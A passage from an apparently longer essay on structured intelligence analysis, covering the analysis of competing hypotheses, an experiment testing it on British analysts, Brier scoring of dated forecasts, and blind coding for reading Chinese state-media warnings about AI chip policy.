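Intelligence agencies have long used structured methods to correct human readers' errors. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, and then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. The final count ignores supporting evidence and how likely each explanation was to begin with. The matrix for Nvidia's chips avoided both problems by multiplying probabilities.

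Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were randomly assigned to a half-day course in the method, and the rest worked as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told the size of each tribe and how common each of twelve characteristics was in it, so there was a correct answer, which was that he was most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46 percent.

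| | Used ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) got analysts to think about which evidence was informative but did not make them more accurate. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the instruction to count only the evidence against each tribe. In a further analysis of the same experiment, the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate than the untrained group's.

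Neglecting the sizes of the tribes was a serious error. The twelve characteristics fit the Acanda about as well as the Conda, but the Acanda make up only 5 percent of the population and the Conda make up 30 percent. An analyst who looked only at the characteristics could easily have chosen the least likely tribe. A reader of Chinese warnings makes the same mistake by matching a new article to the phrases of 1979 without asking how often those phrases have appeared without any action following.

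The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The difference in accuracy was 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 24 points worse to 29 points better. The analysts were also inexperienced, averaging 14 months in the job. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier tests used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate. Analysts of state media seldom have evidence like that. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do even worse with messy evidence, though they did not test this.

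The task also listed all four tribes, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of a possibility they have missed, as the Americans missed North Africa in 1942. Writing down alternatives is still worthwhile because it may bring such a possibility to mind, even if scoring them afterwards is not worthwhile.

### Dated predictions and blind coding

People who know how a crisis ended tend to think the signs were clearer than they were. Heuer devoted a chapter to this hindsight bias. Analysts can guard against it by writing down what they expect, how likely they think it is, and the date by which it should happen. For example, an analyst might write, "There is a 20 percent chance that China will let the pause in its ban on mineral exports lapse on 27 January 2027." Nobody is likely to publish the true motive for the limits on Nvidia's chips, so a useful forecast has to concern an outcome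 that would depend on the motive, such as whether state laboratories get an exemption.

The Brier score grades such forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and analysts get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes an event has a 70 percent chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 100 percent to sound decisive would raise the expected score to 0.30.

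A score means little without something to compare it with, and George's wartime percentage also lacked a comparison. For the nine Chinese warning campaigns that Godwin and Miller studied, forecasting the base rate of 44 percent each time would have scored 0.247. Forecasting 0 percent for the four campaigns over Taiwan and 80 percent for the other five would have scored a better 0.089. But that rule was chosen after seeing the outcomes, so its better score is no evidence that it would work in the next crisis.

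Blind coding reduces the effect of hindsight when people rate old texts. One person removes the dates and anything that reveals the outcome, and two others separately rate how threatening each text is. The first person also removes the outlet's name if the test is of wording alone, but keeps it if the test is of the outlet's authority. A fixed rule should determine which texts are included, such as every Foreign Ministry answer about AI in a given year, so that nobody can choose only the alarming or reassuring ones. Language models are hard to blind because, even with the date removed, a model can still match an editorial of December 1978 to the war that followed. The fairest test uses texts published after the model's training ended.

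Even honest scoring takes time, because a good short record can be luck. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has about a 6 percent chance of getting at least 14 of 20 yes-or-no forecasts right. The major policy changes on Chan and Zhong's list occurred about once every six years, so testing their main index on China alone may take decades. They propose similar indices for North Korea, Cuba and Vietnam, which would provide more cases sooner. Forecasts about export licences, summits and new AI rules would also produce results within months.
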